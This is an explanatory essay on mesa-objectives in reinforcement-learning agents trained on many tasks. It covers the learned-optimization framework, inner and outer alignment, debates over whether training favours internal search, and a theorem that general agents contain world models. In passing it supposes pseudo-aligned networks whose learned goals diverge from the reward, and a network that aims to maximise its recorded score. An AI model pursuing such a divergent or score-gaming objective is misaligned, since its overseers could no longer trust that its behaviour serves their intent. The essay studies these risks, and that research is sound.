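# Mesa-objectives in agents trained by reinforcement learning on many tasks

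## What does it mean for a trained agent to have an objective of its own?

A mesa-objective is a goal that a machine-learning system acquires during training and then uses to choose its outputs. It can differ from the criterion the developers trained the system on. The term comes from AI safety research and matters most for reinforcement learning, where developers specify the reward but cannot directly specify what the resulting system will aim at, or whether it will aim at anything. Training on many unrelated tasks makes it harder to say whether a system has an objective, because it might acquire a separate habit for each task or a single method for pursuing whatever task it receives. The system has an objective in a clear sense only in the second case.

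### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation from its environment and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed. In their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (2018) allow a policy to be anything from a lookup table to a long computation that includes a search. So two policies can take the same actions in the same situations but compute them in quite different ways.

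Training aims at high reward over the long run, and the quantity to maximise is the return:

$$G_0 = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a worked case: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the quicker route wins. Chance usually plays some part in what happens, so training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, averaged over starting situations $s_0$:

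$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_0 \mid s_0\,]\,\big]$$

When an agent trains on many tasks, the outer average is also taken over the tasks. The training distribution is the set of tasks and situations that come up in training, together with how often each occurs. A policy's behaviour in situations outside that distribution doesn't affect its score.

Textbooks commonly describe the reward as the agent's goal. Sutton and Barto call maximising total reward the agent's sole objective, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contains a similar definition. This is a reasonable description of the problem training has to solve, but a less reliable description of the policy it produces. These books use "agent" for both a learning algorithm and the policy that the algorithm adjusts. The algorithm uses the reward to change the parameters of the policy network,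 which are the stored numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. The policy normally receives only observations. After training, the network continues to choose actions based on its input and its final parameters, whether or not anyone is still computing a reward.

Methods also differ in whether they use a model of the environment, which predicts what will follow a given action. Q-learning is model-free. It learns to estimate the return that follows each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Model-based methods learn a model, or start from one that the designers supply (the rules of chess, say), and use it to plan. In what Murphy calls decision-time planning, the agent searches over possible futures, scores them, takes the first step of the best one and then plans again from the resulting situation. He points out that the same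 model can then be used with any reward function, which helps when goals change. However, this kind of planning is slower because every action needs a new search.

These labels describe the method engineers chose, not what a large network computes after training. A network trained by a model-free method might still have learned to do something like planning within its layers.

### One network, three kinds of task

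Our example is a single neural network trained on a mixture of tasks. Each episode begins with a written task description $c$ and an observation $o$. The task may be to win a board game, in which case $o$ is the current position, or to answer a question or estimate the probability of a future event, in which case $o$ contains the relevant text. The network receives a reward of 1 for a win or a correct answer, and for a forecast it receives a score that rises with accuracy. Murphy would call this multi-task training because both the way the environment works and the rewards change from task to task.

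The network could learn separate rules for each task. In games, it could learn to make particular moves when certain patterns appear on the board. For questions, it could learn to associate phrasings with stored facts, and for forecasts, it could learn how often each category of event typically happens. The rules might share the parts of the network that process text, but no common procedure would decide what to do.

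Alternatively, the network could learn one plan-evaluating strategy and use it everywhere:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[\,U(\text{outcome of } p;\; c)\,\big]$$

In this formula, $p$ is a candidate plan, $M$ is the network's world model (whatever information inside the network predicts the results of its actions, given $o$), and $U$ scores how well an outcome fulfils the task $c$. The network considers plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores those outcomes against the task description and carries out the plan with the highest score. It uses the same procedure for every task, with a different $c$. The formula closely resembles the standard one for decision-time planning, which picks the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward over the next few steps plus the estimated value of the situation at the end of those steps.

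In the board game, an action is a legal move and the outcome is the final result. $M$ has to predict the opponent's replies. If it gives a 62 per cent chance of winning after a knight move and 55 per cent after a pawn move, the network moves the knight, waits for the reply and searches again. $p$ has to stand for a plan with branches rather than a fixed list of moves, because the right second move depends on what the opponent does. In a small example from Murphy, every fixed two-step list earns at most 20 on average, while an agent that sees where its first step led before choosing the second can guarantee itself 30.

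Now suppose $c$ is "What is 17 × 24?" An action is a piece of text, a plan is a whole answer (perhaps with the working), and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. Nothing the network writes will change the product, so $M$ has no opponent to predict. $M$ has to predict whether "408" is correct, and searching over plans means comparing candidate answers or lines of working. Even here, "correct" could mean either true or accepted by the grader, and a training run with a reliable grader rewards both readings equally.

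For the forecast, the action is to state a probability $q$, and the outcome is that number together with what later happens. Let the score be $1 - (q - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and suppose $M$ assigns the event a probability of 0.7. The expected score is then 0.75 for stating 0.5, 0.79 for stating 0.7, and 0.75 for stating 0.9. The best plan is always to report $M$'s probability, at least when the forecast has no influence on the event, so a network could report it without comparing alternatives. Search would help only at an earlier stage, for example in choosing which considerations to work through first.

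So one formula can describe good performance on all three tasks, but that is no evidence that training produces a network that computes it. The plan-evaluating strategy is a hypothesis about how the network works internally. As the forecasting case shows, a shortcut could easily produce the same performance. A network might also combine the two, searching in games and relying on recall for questions.

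### Optimizers, base objectives and mesa-objectives

The usual vocabulary for this hypothesis comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters, repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the score. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, also known as the outer objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected return.

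The base optimizer may produce a network that is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and they call the criterion it uses to select among its possible outputs its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimizer found that correlated with good performance in training, rather than one a programmer specified.

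Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs internally, not just on how good its results are. Hubinger and colleagues borrow an example from Daniel Filan of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very reliably but runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. Similarly, training has optimized most image classifiers for low error, but they generally do not optimize anything themselves as they sort pictures.

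A system's behavioural objective is what it appears to pursue, judged from its behaviour alone. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed actions. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, because one can always write down an objective that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. A bottle cap has little objective beyond this behavioural one.

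In the example, the network with separate rules wins games, so its behavioural objective may look much like winning, but it has no mesa-objective. The plan-evaluating network has one, which is $U$ with the current task description filled in. $M$ is not part of that objective because it only predicts. An observer who watched both networks during training might see no difference between them.

The mesa-optimizer here is the whole network. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing it as a subagent that has emerged inside the network, as readers often did with the earlier term "inner optimizer". Gradient descent finds parameters that score well, and those parameters may work partly by search. As an example of such a network, Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose designers built a tree search into its calculations. They suggest that an ordinary Q-learning network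 with enough capacity could learn a similar algorithm without having it built in.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Hubinger, in effect, why the definition should depend on a network's internals. Filan's reasoning was that gradient descent mostly selects on behaviour and researchers know little about what goes on inside networks, so a behavioural definition ought to be easier to work with. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a network that searches from one that produces the same outputs using heuristics, though the two may act very differently in new situations. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well, and he argued that those biases act on internal structure.

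Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system differently, as a physically closed system that contains both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it works on. The system must tend to move from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, even when disturbed. The rule-following network, together with the board and the opponent, could well count as one if the network won from many positions against many styles of play. Flint's definition suits the question of where the world is likely to end up. It does not help much in deciding whether one procedure or a hundred separate rules took it there, and the 2019 definition is better for that.

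Whether a system uses search is only a rough test of whether it has an objective. Sutton and Barto describe a tic-tac-toe program that keeps a table of its estimated chances of winning from every position. It looks up the positions its possible moves would lead to and usually chooses the move with the best estimate. Comparing options by an explicit score resembles search, but the program looks only one move ahead, and nearly all of its skill comes from estimates learned in past games. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

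### Inner and outer alignment

If a network has a mesa-objective, its choices can differ from what its designers intended in two ways, which correspond to two alignment problems. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the intended goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

Suppose the designers want true answers and reward agreement with an answer key. If the key contains popular misconceptions, training favours repeating them, which is a failure of outer alignment. Now suppose the key is perfect, but the network's $U$ rates candidate answers by how much they sound like an encyclopedia. The network does well as long as the correct answers to the training questions all sound that way, but it starts to give wrong answers when the questions change. This is a failure of inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues use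 the term pseudo-alignment for agreement between $U$ and the reward that holds on the training data but breaks down elsewhere.

A network of separate rules cannot have an inner alignment problem in this strict sense, because it has no mesa-objective that could differ from the base objective. It can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Hubinger and colleagues therefore allow that developers might avoid the inner alignment problem if they could reliably prevent mesa-optimizers from arising.

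Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) still treats outer and inner alignment under separate headings. Alex Turner thinks the division is a mistake. According to CHAI's 2023 summary of his essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes the prevalent strategy as capturing what people want in a loss function (a measure that training tries to minimize), training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. He argues that each step introduces either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

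He seems right at least that a reward can shape a network well without fully stating what anyone wants from it. If the reward is flawed, a network's mesa-objective might differ from it by being closer to what the designers intended, which would count as an inner alignment failure but a welcome one. A network whose mesa-objective is to maximise its recorded score could match the base objective exactly and still be something nobody wanted. The designers care about how the mesa-objective compares with the intended goal, and comparing each with the reward separately is mainly useful for finding the source of a mismatch.

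## Why would training on many tasks favour a planner over a collection of rules?

Training can change a network only so much, and learning separate rules for every task can quickly reach that limit. A planner works out what to do when it is given a task, and it has to learn how to do this only once. Most arguments for expecting a planner start from this difference. They differ in which resource they treat as limited, though, and the case for a planner looks much stronger if training effort is scarce than if run-time computation is.

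### One budget, many tasks

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits. One bit halves the range of options, so picking the best of 32 candidates takes 5 bits. They hypothesise that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits, because all the policies that do worse must be ruled out. Training can rule them out in advance by tuning the network's responses, and the network can do some of this at run time by comparing actions in the situation it faces.

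Their model has $N$ task instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training supplies $P$ bits of optimization in total, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network applies $x$ bits of its own in each instance, and training has to spend $f(x)$ bits to give it that ability. Whatever remains goes on tuning, and the $N$ instances have to share it. If training settles on the $x$ that gives each instance the most optimization overall, then

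$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\; \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \qquad f(x) \le P.$$

Learning a bit of search ability once benefits every instance, whereas adding one more bit of tuning to each of the $N$ instances takes $N$ bits. Learning more search is therefore worthwhile as long as the next bit of it takes fewer than $N$ bits to learn.

The paper leaves $f$ unspecified. To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, let $f(x) = 10x^2$ and $P = 10{,}000$. The best $x$ is then $N/20$, until the budget runs out at $x = \sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6.

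| Instances ($N$) | Bits of search ($x^*$) | Bits of tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 9,999.975 | 10,000.025 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With one instance, search adds almost nothing. With 100, the network gains only 2.5 bits over one that doesn't search at all. With 1,000, the best amount of search would be 50 bits, but building that would take 25,000 bits, which is more than the budget allows, so the whole budget goes to search and produces 31.6 bits. Search contributes more than tuning once there are about 365 instances. On these numbers, a network trained on a moderate variety of tasks would still get most of its skill from rules.

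The most important assumption is that every instance needs a wholly distinct policy, but real tasks overlap. A rule about protecting the king applies in millions of chess positions, and a network that has stored the boiling point of water can use it in many questions. Suppose the 1,000 instances fall into 20 families, and one policy serves each family. Tuning then has to cover only 20 cases, so the best $x$ drops from 31.6 to 1, and each family gets 499.5 bits of tuning. The result depends on how many unrelated policies good performance requires, and nobody can determine that number from a list of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues admit a related problem, that $N$ is vague because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels.

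The model also assumes that the number of bits needed to learn to search does not depend on $N$. The paper justifies this by arguing that an optimization algorithm looks much the same in every environment, which it concedes is only roughly true. The assumption seems doubtful for a network that also has to learn its world model. Searching over chess moves requires knowing how the pieces move, but that knowledge doesn't help with searching over answers, which requires some way to tell a good answer from a bad one. If each instance requires 5 bits of such knowledge before search is useful, search gives an advantage only above 200 instances in the example.

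Run-time computation also limits search. An agent that searches by listing candidates must examine about 3.3 billion of them to get 31.6 bits. If it has time for only 1,024, $x$ can't exceed 10, and at $N = 1{,}000$ the best available split is 10 bits of search and 9 of tuning. Extra bits help only if the task is hard enough to need them; tic-tac-toe, for example, can be played perfectly with simple rules. If 40 bits were enough for a perfect score on every instance, tuning alone would be sufficient for $N$ up to 250.

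The model supports the claim that, other things being equal, more unrelated tasks make learned search more worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues suggest on this basis that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by building many narrow systems instead of one general one. Experiments that vary the number of tasks are needed to determine where real training falls on the curve.

### The compression argument

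The same paper makes a separate argument that does not depend on training on many tasks. Training procedures tend to produce simple policies rather than complex ones that score equally well, and a search procedure can be a very compact way to encode a complex policy. The network can store a way of finding the right response instead of storing the response to every situation.

The paper's example is a network that must output a path through one long, complicated maze. Memorizing the path means storing every turn, which takes about 10,000 bits if the route passes 10,000 two-way junctions. A program that finds a path through any maze might take 2,000 bits (another invented figure), however long the maze is. A training procedure that selected the shortest successful program would therefore pick the general maze-solver, even if training contained only one maze. In the budget model, by contrast,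 there is hardly any reason to learn search when $N = 1$. The results differ because the budget model measures the effort of finding a policy, while the maze argument measures the length of the policy's description.

Compression also requires some regularity in the task. Go, chess and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but one high-level strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works in all of them. A classifier trained on random noise has no comparable strategy to learn.

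*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) proves a version of the claim that simple environments can require complicated policies. In its main example, the state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each of the two actions shifts the digits one place to the left and drops the leading digit. One action also adds $2^{-H}$, which in effect flips the digit that has just arrived at position $H$. The agent earns roughly 1 whenever the leading digit is 1, and $H$ is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. The best policy is to flip digit $H+1$ if it is 0, so that a 1 eventually reaches the front.

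A graph of the dynamics needs at most three straight-line pieces for each action. The optimal policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or 2,048 when $H = 10$, because the relevant digit keeps alternating as the state runs from 0 to 1. Any policy that earns at least 92 per cent of the best possible reward needs exponentially many pieces, so networks of fixed depth and moderate width cannot represent one. An agent that plans by looking $k$ steps ahead with the simple dynamics, and then uses an estimate of future reward, needs an estimate with only $2^{H-k+1}$ pieces, so each step of lookahead halves the number of pieces needed.

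Some randomly generated environments also have simple dynamics but complex optimal policies. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 environments whose dynamics had at most four pieces, and 8.6 per cent of these environments had optimal policies with more than 100 pieces. When they used a generator designed to produce more fluctuation, 68.7 per cent had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. In one of these environments, a Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden units was still well short of the best reward after a million trajectories. Adding a planner that looked three steps ahead using learned dynamics brought the reward close to the optimum.

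However, the planner was ordinary code that the researchers ran on top of the network. When they built the repeated lookahead into a deep network, the network was hard to train even in a toy environment. They also searched realistic environments, including simulated humanoid control and robotic manipulation, for any whose optimal values a large enough network could not represent, and found none. And although the optimal policy in their own example is very hard for a shallow network to represent, it has a very short description, "read one digit and flip it if it is 0", which involves no search.

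Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap using logic circuits. In a broad class of environments, small constant-depth circuits can compute the dynamics and rewards, but constant-depth circuits for the optimal Q-function (the best return available after each action) must be exponentially large. In their experiments on simulated physics tasks, networks also approximated the dynamics and rewards with less error than they did the optimal Q-function.

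An agent only has to choose good actions, and it can sometimes do that without estimating returns. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes environments in which simple circuits can compute the dynamics, the rewards and the optimal policy, and only the value function is hard to compute. In one of them, the agent uses each action to attempt one node of a logic circuit, and if the node's inputs are already known, the attempt succeeds two times in three. A rule for acting in that environment is about as simple as a model of it, so compression doesn't favour a planner there.

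### Does gradient descent favour short programs?

Even if the shortest good policy is a search, the argument only works if training prefers short policies. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) disputes that it does. A short program can be very slow. The shortest sorting program may be one that shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, which would take too long to be useful. Human programmers like short programs because they save the programmers' own time, but gradient descent works with a network whose size and depth are already fixed. Vendrov's example allows at most 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Training adjusts the parameters to make the best use of those resources. Any computation used for search is then unavailable for running a better policy directly,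 and a shorter description brings no benefit to make up for that.

In Vendrov's view, gradient descent favours small weights. Developers often add weight decay to training, which pushes weights towards zero by penalising the sum of their squares. A network with small weights may generalise well without having a short description.

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that training is more likely to find compact policies because they occupy more of the space of possible parameter settings. If a policy needs only a few of the network's parameters, the rest can vary without changing what the network does. In the comments, Vendrov doubted this. He argued that if so many parameters were free, engineers ought to be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but he estimated that at the time they managed a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply.

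Lucius Bushnaq replied that half of the directions in parameter space being free would already be a lot, and that free directions need not match individual parameters that someone could delete. He also described unfinished mathematics hinting that small weights and short descriptions may be closely related. Networks that compute fewer independent features sit in broader regions of good solutions, and he expected weight penalties to push towards such networks. Vendrov said his view depended on whether small weights and short descriptions are roughly equivalent. If they are not, the compression argument relies on a premise that nobody in the exchange established.

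Hubinger and colleagues were unsure how strongly real training procedures select for mesa-optimizers, and they discuss several features that could make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search procedures that would not fit in a small one, but it also has more room for memorized responses and less pressure to compress. A penalty on running time should work against search, because rules worked out in advance give faster answers. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer.

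Memory should help, since a network that can store intermediate results can spread a search over many steps. *Searching for Search* (2022) explains why this matters for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. In a single pass, information moves up through a fixed number of layers and never returns to the same layer. The layers also have separate parameters, so if a search has to evaluate positions at five different depths in the network, training has to produce the evaluation procedure five times, and search loses much of its compactness. A model that writes out its working before it answers avoids part of this restriction, because it applies the same parameters again for each new piece of text and can read what it wrote earlier. This objection to search therefore has less force for agents that reason at length in text than for networks that must answer in one pass.

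Gradient descent also has to be able to reach a search procedure through a series of small improvements, however well the finished procedure would score. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a large part of a search algorithm might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If we add this requirement to the worked example and suppose that the simplest usable search takes 2,250 bits to learn, search does better than rules only above 300 instances. Even then, training would have to use those bits before performance improved, and gradient descent has no mechanism for planning ahead in this way. The obstacle is smaller if the components are useful separately. A network might first learn to predict an opponent's reply because the prediction improves its rules, and only later use such predictions to compare moves.

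### General-purpose search

Wentworth expects to find general-purpose search in trained systems, by which he means any process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. Such a process need not look at many complete plans. Much of the scepticism about learned search comes from picturing it as a procedure that lists complete plans and discards the bad ones. Wentworth calls this "babble and prune" and agrees that it is usually far too inefficient for training to select.

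His example is a trip to the grocery store. Someone with a full calendar looks for a free slot first, because time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. If they plan to buy frozen food, they pick a slot that lets them go straight home afterwards. Each step eliminates a huge number of plans without examining them individually.

Breaking a problem into subproblems has a similar effect. A program that looks for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first find routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland. If a plan has 20 steps and 10 options at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans. If the problem splits into four independent stretches of five steps, a planner has to compare only $4 \times 10^5$ possibilities. Real problems seldom split so cleanly, but even an imperfect division can make an otherwise impossible search feasible.

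Each subproblem is itself a planning problem, so a network can solve it with the same procedure if that procedure can take a new goal as input. Wentworth argues that this recursion favours a search that takes its goal as input over one with a built-in goal. The network, or someone editing it, could then also redirect the search by giving it a different goal. Training could favour such a search even if the network's overall task never changed, because the subgoals would still vary.

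An efficient search also needs heuristics, and these look at first like a way for task-specific rules to return. If every new task called for its own heuristics, a general planner would have little advantage. Wentworth's answer is that a network can generate heuristics by a general method. The best-understood one is relaxation, which works as follows:

1. Ignore most of the constraints on the problem.
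2. Solve the easier problem that remains.
3. Use the solution to guide the search on the full problem.

In a maze, a planner can roughly estimate how promising each position is by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance to the exit. The path-finding algorithm A* can combine this estimate with the distance already travelled to decide where to explore next. The planner for the grocery trip also relaxes its problem, first considering only the calendar and then bringing back the other constraints.

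Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for driving between almost any two cities, and a busy person planning a holiday or a workout does well to look for a free slot first. Wentworth attributes this to the environment's constraints, such as physical laws, money and the number of hours in a day, which stay the same whatever the goal. A network that learned these heuristics once could use them for many goals. It could also store solutions to recurring subproblems.

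In a comment on Wentworth's post, Vendrov called general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, and said the post had moved him substantially toward that view despite the computational cost. He thought recursion strengthened the case further, but only in recurrent architectures, which can run the same part of the network repeatedly. He still rejected the compression argument, at least for the way developers trained networks at the time. His original post had already made an exception for domains such as randomized mazes, which have few regularities for shortcuts to exploit.

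Some of the disagreement was about what "search" means. Vendrov had defined it as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. By that definition, a person who solves a problem mostly by analogy and examines a few dozen possibilities is barely searching, but Wentworth would count this as a central case of search. Whether a network has a mesa-objective depends less on how many candidates it evaluates than on whether a goal represented in the network determines which plan it returns.

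### Search against specialised heuristics

In the comments on an earlier Wentworth post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Rohin Shah gave a different reason to doubt that trained networks would rely on search. He considers search less efficient than heuristics and expects developers to select very hard for efficiency. A network that can perform $10^{15}$ operations cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It could compare 10 plans, or a million, but then whatever proposed those plans has already done most of the narrowing. Picking the best of a million plans supplies about 20 bits of information, while narrowing $10^{100}$ possibilities down to that million supplies about 312.

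Wentworth replied that relaxation could supply the proposals. Shah asked why a network that only ever pursues one goal would not fill up with heuristics specific to that goal. Wentworth said he was picturing a network with a search subroutine that it calls repeatedly on different subproblems. Shah agreed that this design was plausible and that his point about efficiency did not clearly apply to it. He had mainly overlooked the recursion. He still expected systems closely tuned to their training domains, in which search plays a "more cursory role".

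Another commenter on the same post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines tree search with highly specialised methods for judging whether a move is likely to win. If someone gave it a goal about the number of its pawns instead, the tree search would still run, but those judgements would no longer guide it. Its tables of solved endgames would be useless, and someone would have to compute new ones. The commenter also argued that good heuristics tend to multiply a program's speed, so a general method that lacked them could not compete. The example is a problem for Wentworth's claim about heuristics and goals, because most of the valuable heuristics fail to transfer even though the rules of chess, which are the environment here, stay the same.

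The Stockfish example weakens the argument less when the agent trains on many goals. Stockfish's developers wanted it to win, so they had no reason to avoid heuristics that only help with winning. A network that receives a different goal in each episode would do badly if it relied on heuristics that only help with one goal. It might still learn specialised heuristics for the goals it receives most often and use a general procedure for the rest.

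Variety of goals and variety of environments also have different effects. Wentworth's argument fits best when the goals vary but the environment stays the same. For example, an agent that does hundreds of different jobs on the same computer can reuse what it knows about files, programs and deadlines. The mixture of board games, questions and forecasts is a harder case for the argument. The constraints on how a knight moves don't help with multiplying 17 by 24, so the network would have to learn new heuristics, or at least a new world model from which to generate them.

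### Where a planner is most likely

The best argument for a planner is that agents often face situations for which they could not have memorized even a roughly correct response. Thane Ruthenis made this argument in a comment on Wentworth's post about general-purpose search. If failure is heavily penalized, such situations put direct pressure on the agent to be general, whether or not training favours short programs. Developers already create some of this pressure by not repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that his post had left out this argument and called it very important.

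This is close to the budget model with a very large $N$, and the same caution applies. An old rule can still work in a situation whose details are new. Most chess positions beyond the opening are new to the player, yet "don't leave the queen undefended" remains good advice. Training strongly favours planning only when rules carried over from other situations fail, the agent can predict the results of its actions well enough to compare them, and it has enough computation to do so.

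Chess meets these conditions in sharp tactical positions, where one unusual detail can make the general advice wrong. Factual questions rarely meet them, because comparing answers can't supply a fact that the network hasn't stored. Long proofs and calculations are more likely to meet them, since the network can try an approach, check it and go back. In forecasting, base rates will often be hard to beat, although working through several ways events could unfold might help when the question is about something unprecedented. So one network may well plan in some episodes and rely on rules in others.

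Even when the agent planned, specialised heuristics would probably propose most of its options. This matters for what the agent's objective is, because $U$ in the formula for the plan-evaluating strategy scores only the candidate plans it is given. If training has biased those heuristics towards certain kinds of plan, the agent's behaviour will reflect that bias even when $U$ is exactly what the designers wanted.

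## Must an agent that succeeds at many tasks contain a model of its environment?

A network can't compare plans by their results unless something inside it predicts those results. It is hard to settle by argument whether training tends to produce a network that compares plans this way, but we can instead ask what an agent must have learned if it succeeds at its tasks. If success at many tasks is impossible without a world model, then any sufficiently capable agent, whatever method produced it, has at least the $M$ in the plan-evaluating strategy.

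The best-known older result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must have a model of that system, although people often cite it as proof of this. It shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable it is) must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpret that fixed mapping from states to actions as the model, but the mapping can assign the same action to every state. For example, a heater that is permanently on might keep a room in a cold climate at the right temperature, and nobody could learn anything about the climate by studying its policy.

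### The theorem on long goals

Richens and colleagues wanted "model" to mean something that can predict what will happen. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. If it takes action $a$ in state $s$, it arrives in state $s'$ with a probability $P$ that depends on all three. These transition probabilities never change, there are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities with a known limit on its error.

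The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, whether now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and a composite goal lets the agent complete any one of several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a list of repair steps in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

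The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and it returns an action without any randomness. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.25$ has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that this limit holds for every composite goal up to depth $n$. The agent's policy then determines an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with

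$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent is flawless and 0.1 if $\delta = 0.5$. An agent with $\delta = 0.9$ would also have an error of at most about 0.07 if it kept to that failure rate on goals of depth 1,001. But for a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound for a flawless agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be consistent with the theorem.

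Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's proposal that intelligent behaviour does not need internal representations because the world is its own best model. Model-free training methods may still produce general agents, but if Richens and colleagues are right, any such agent will have learned a model of its environment.

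### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof is a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to $s'$. The investigator does not need to watch the agent try it, and can instead offer the agent a series of bets:

1. Choose a number of attempts $m$ and a threshold $k$.
2. Give the agent a goal that requires it to go to $s$ and take action $a$, $m$ times in all. It can achieve the goal by opening with one action and then landing in $s'$ at most $k$ times, or by opening with a different action and then landing in $s'$ more than $k$ times.
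3. Record only the opening action, which commits the agent to one of the two bets.
4. Raise $k$ from 0 and find the first value at which the agent bets on "at most $k$". Dividing that value by $m$ gives the estimate.

The agent can always get back to $s$ eventually, and the goal has no time limit. The number of times it lands in $s'$ is therefore like the number of heads from a biased coin, and skill doesn't affect it. The agent can only improve its chances by choosing the better bet.

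With 10 attempts and a true probability of 0.3, the choices look like this:

| Threshold $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Choice if $\delta = 0$ | Choice if $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more | more |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more | more |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most | at most |

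A flawless agent switches at 3, which gives the correct estimate of 0.3. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ can take the worse bet if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. It might first switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be from 0.2 to 0.4. More attempts narrow this range, because the proportion of successes settles closer to the true probability. Each attempt adds two subgoals and the opening action adds one, so a goal with 50 attempts has depth 101.

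Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. The full procedure uses only a small fraction of the goals covered by the theorem's assumption, roughly one per threshold for each transition. The model could therefore be recovered even from an agent that did well on these goals and failed at all the others.

### Agents that broke the assumptions

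Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on records of random wandering from 500 to 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones.

For agents trained on 10,000 steps, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals up to depth 10 to 0.034 with goals up to depth 50 and 0.031 with goals up to depth 600. For agents trained on 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155 over the same range. Presumably the procedure recovered those agents' beliefs well enough, but the beliefs were inaccurate.

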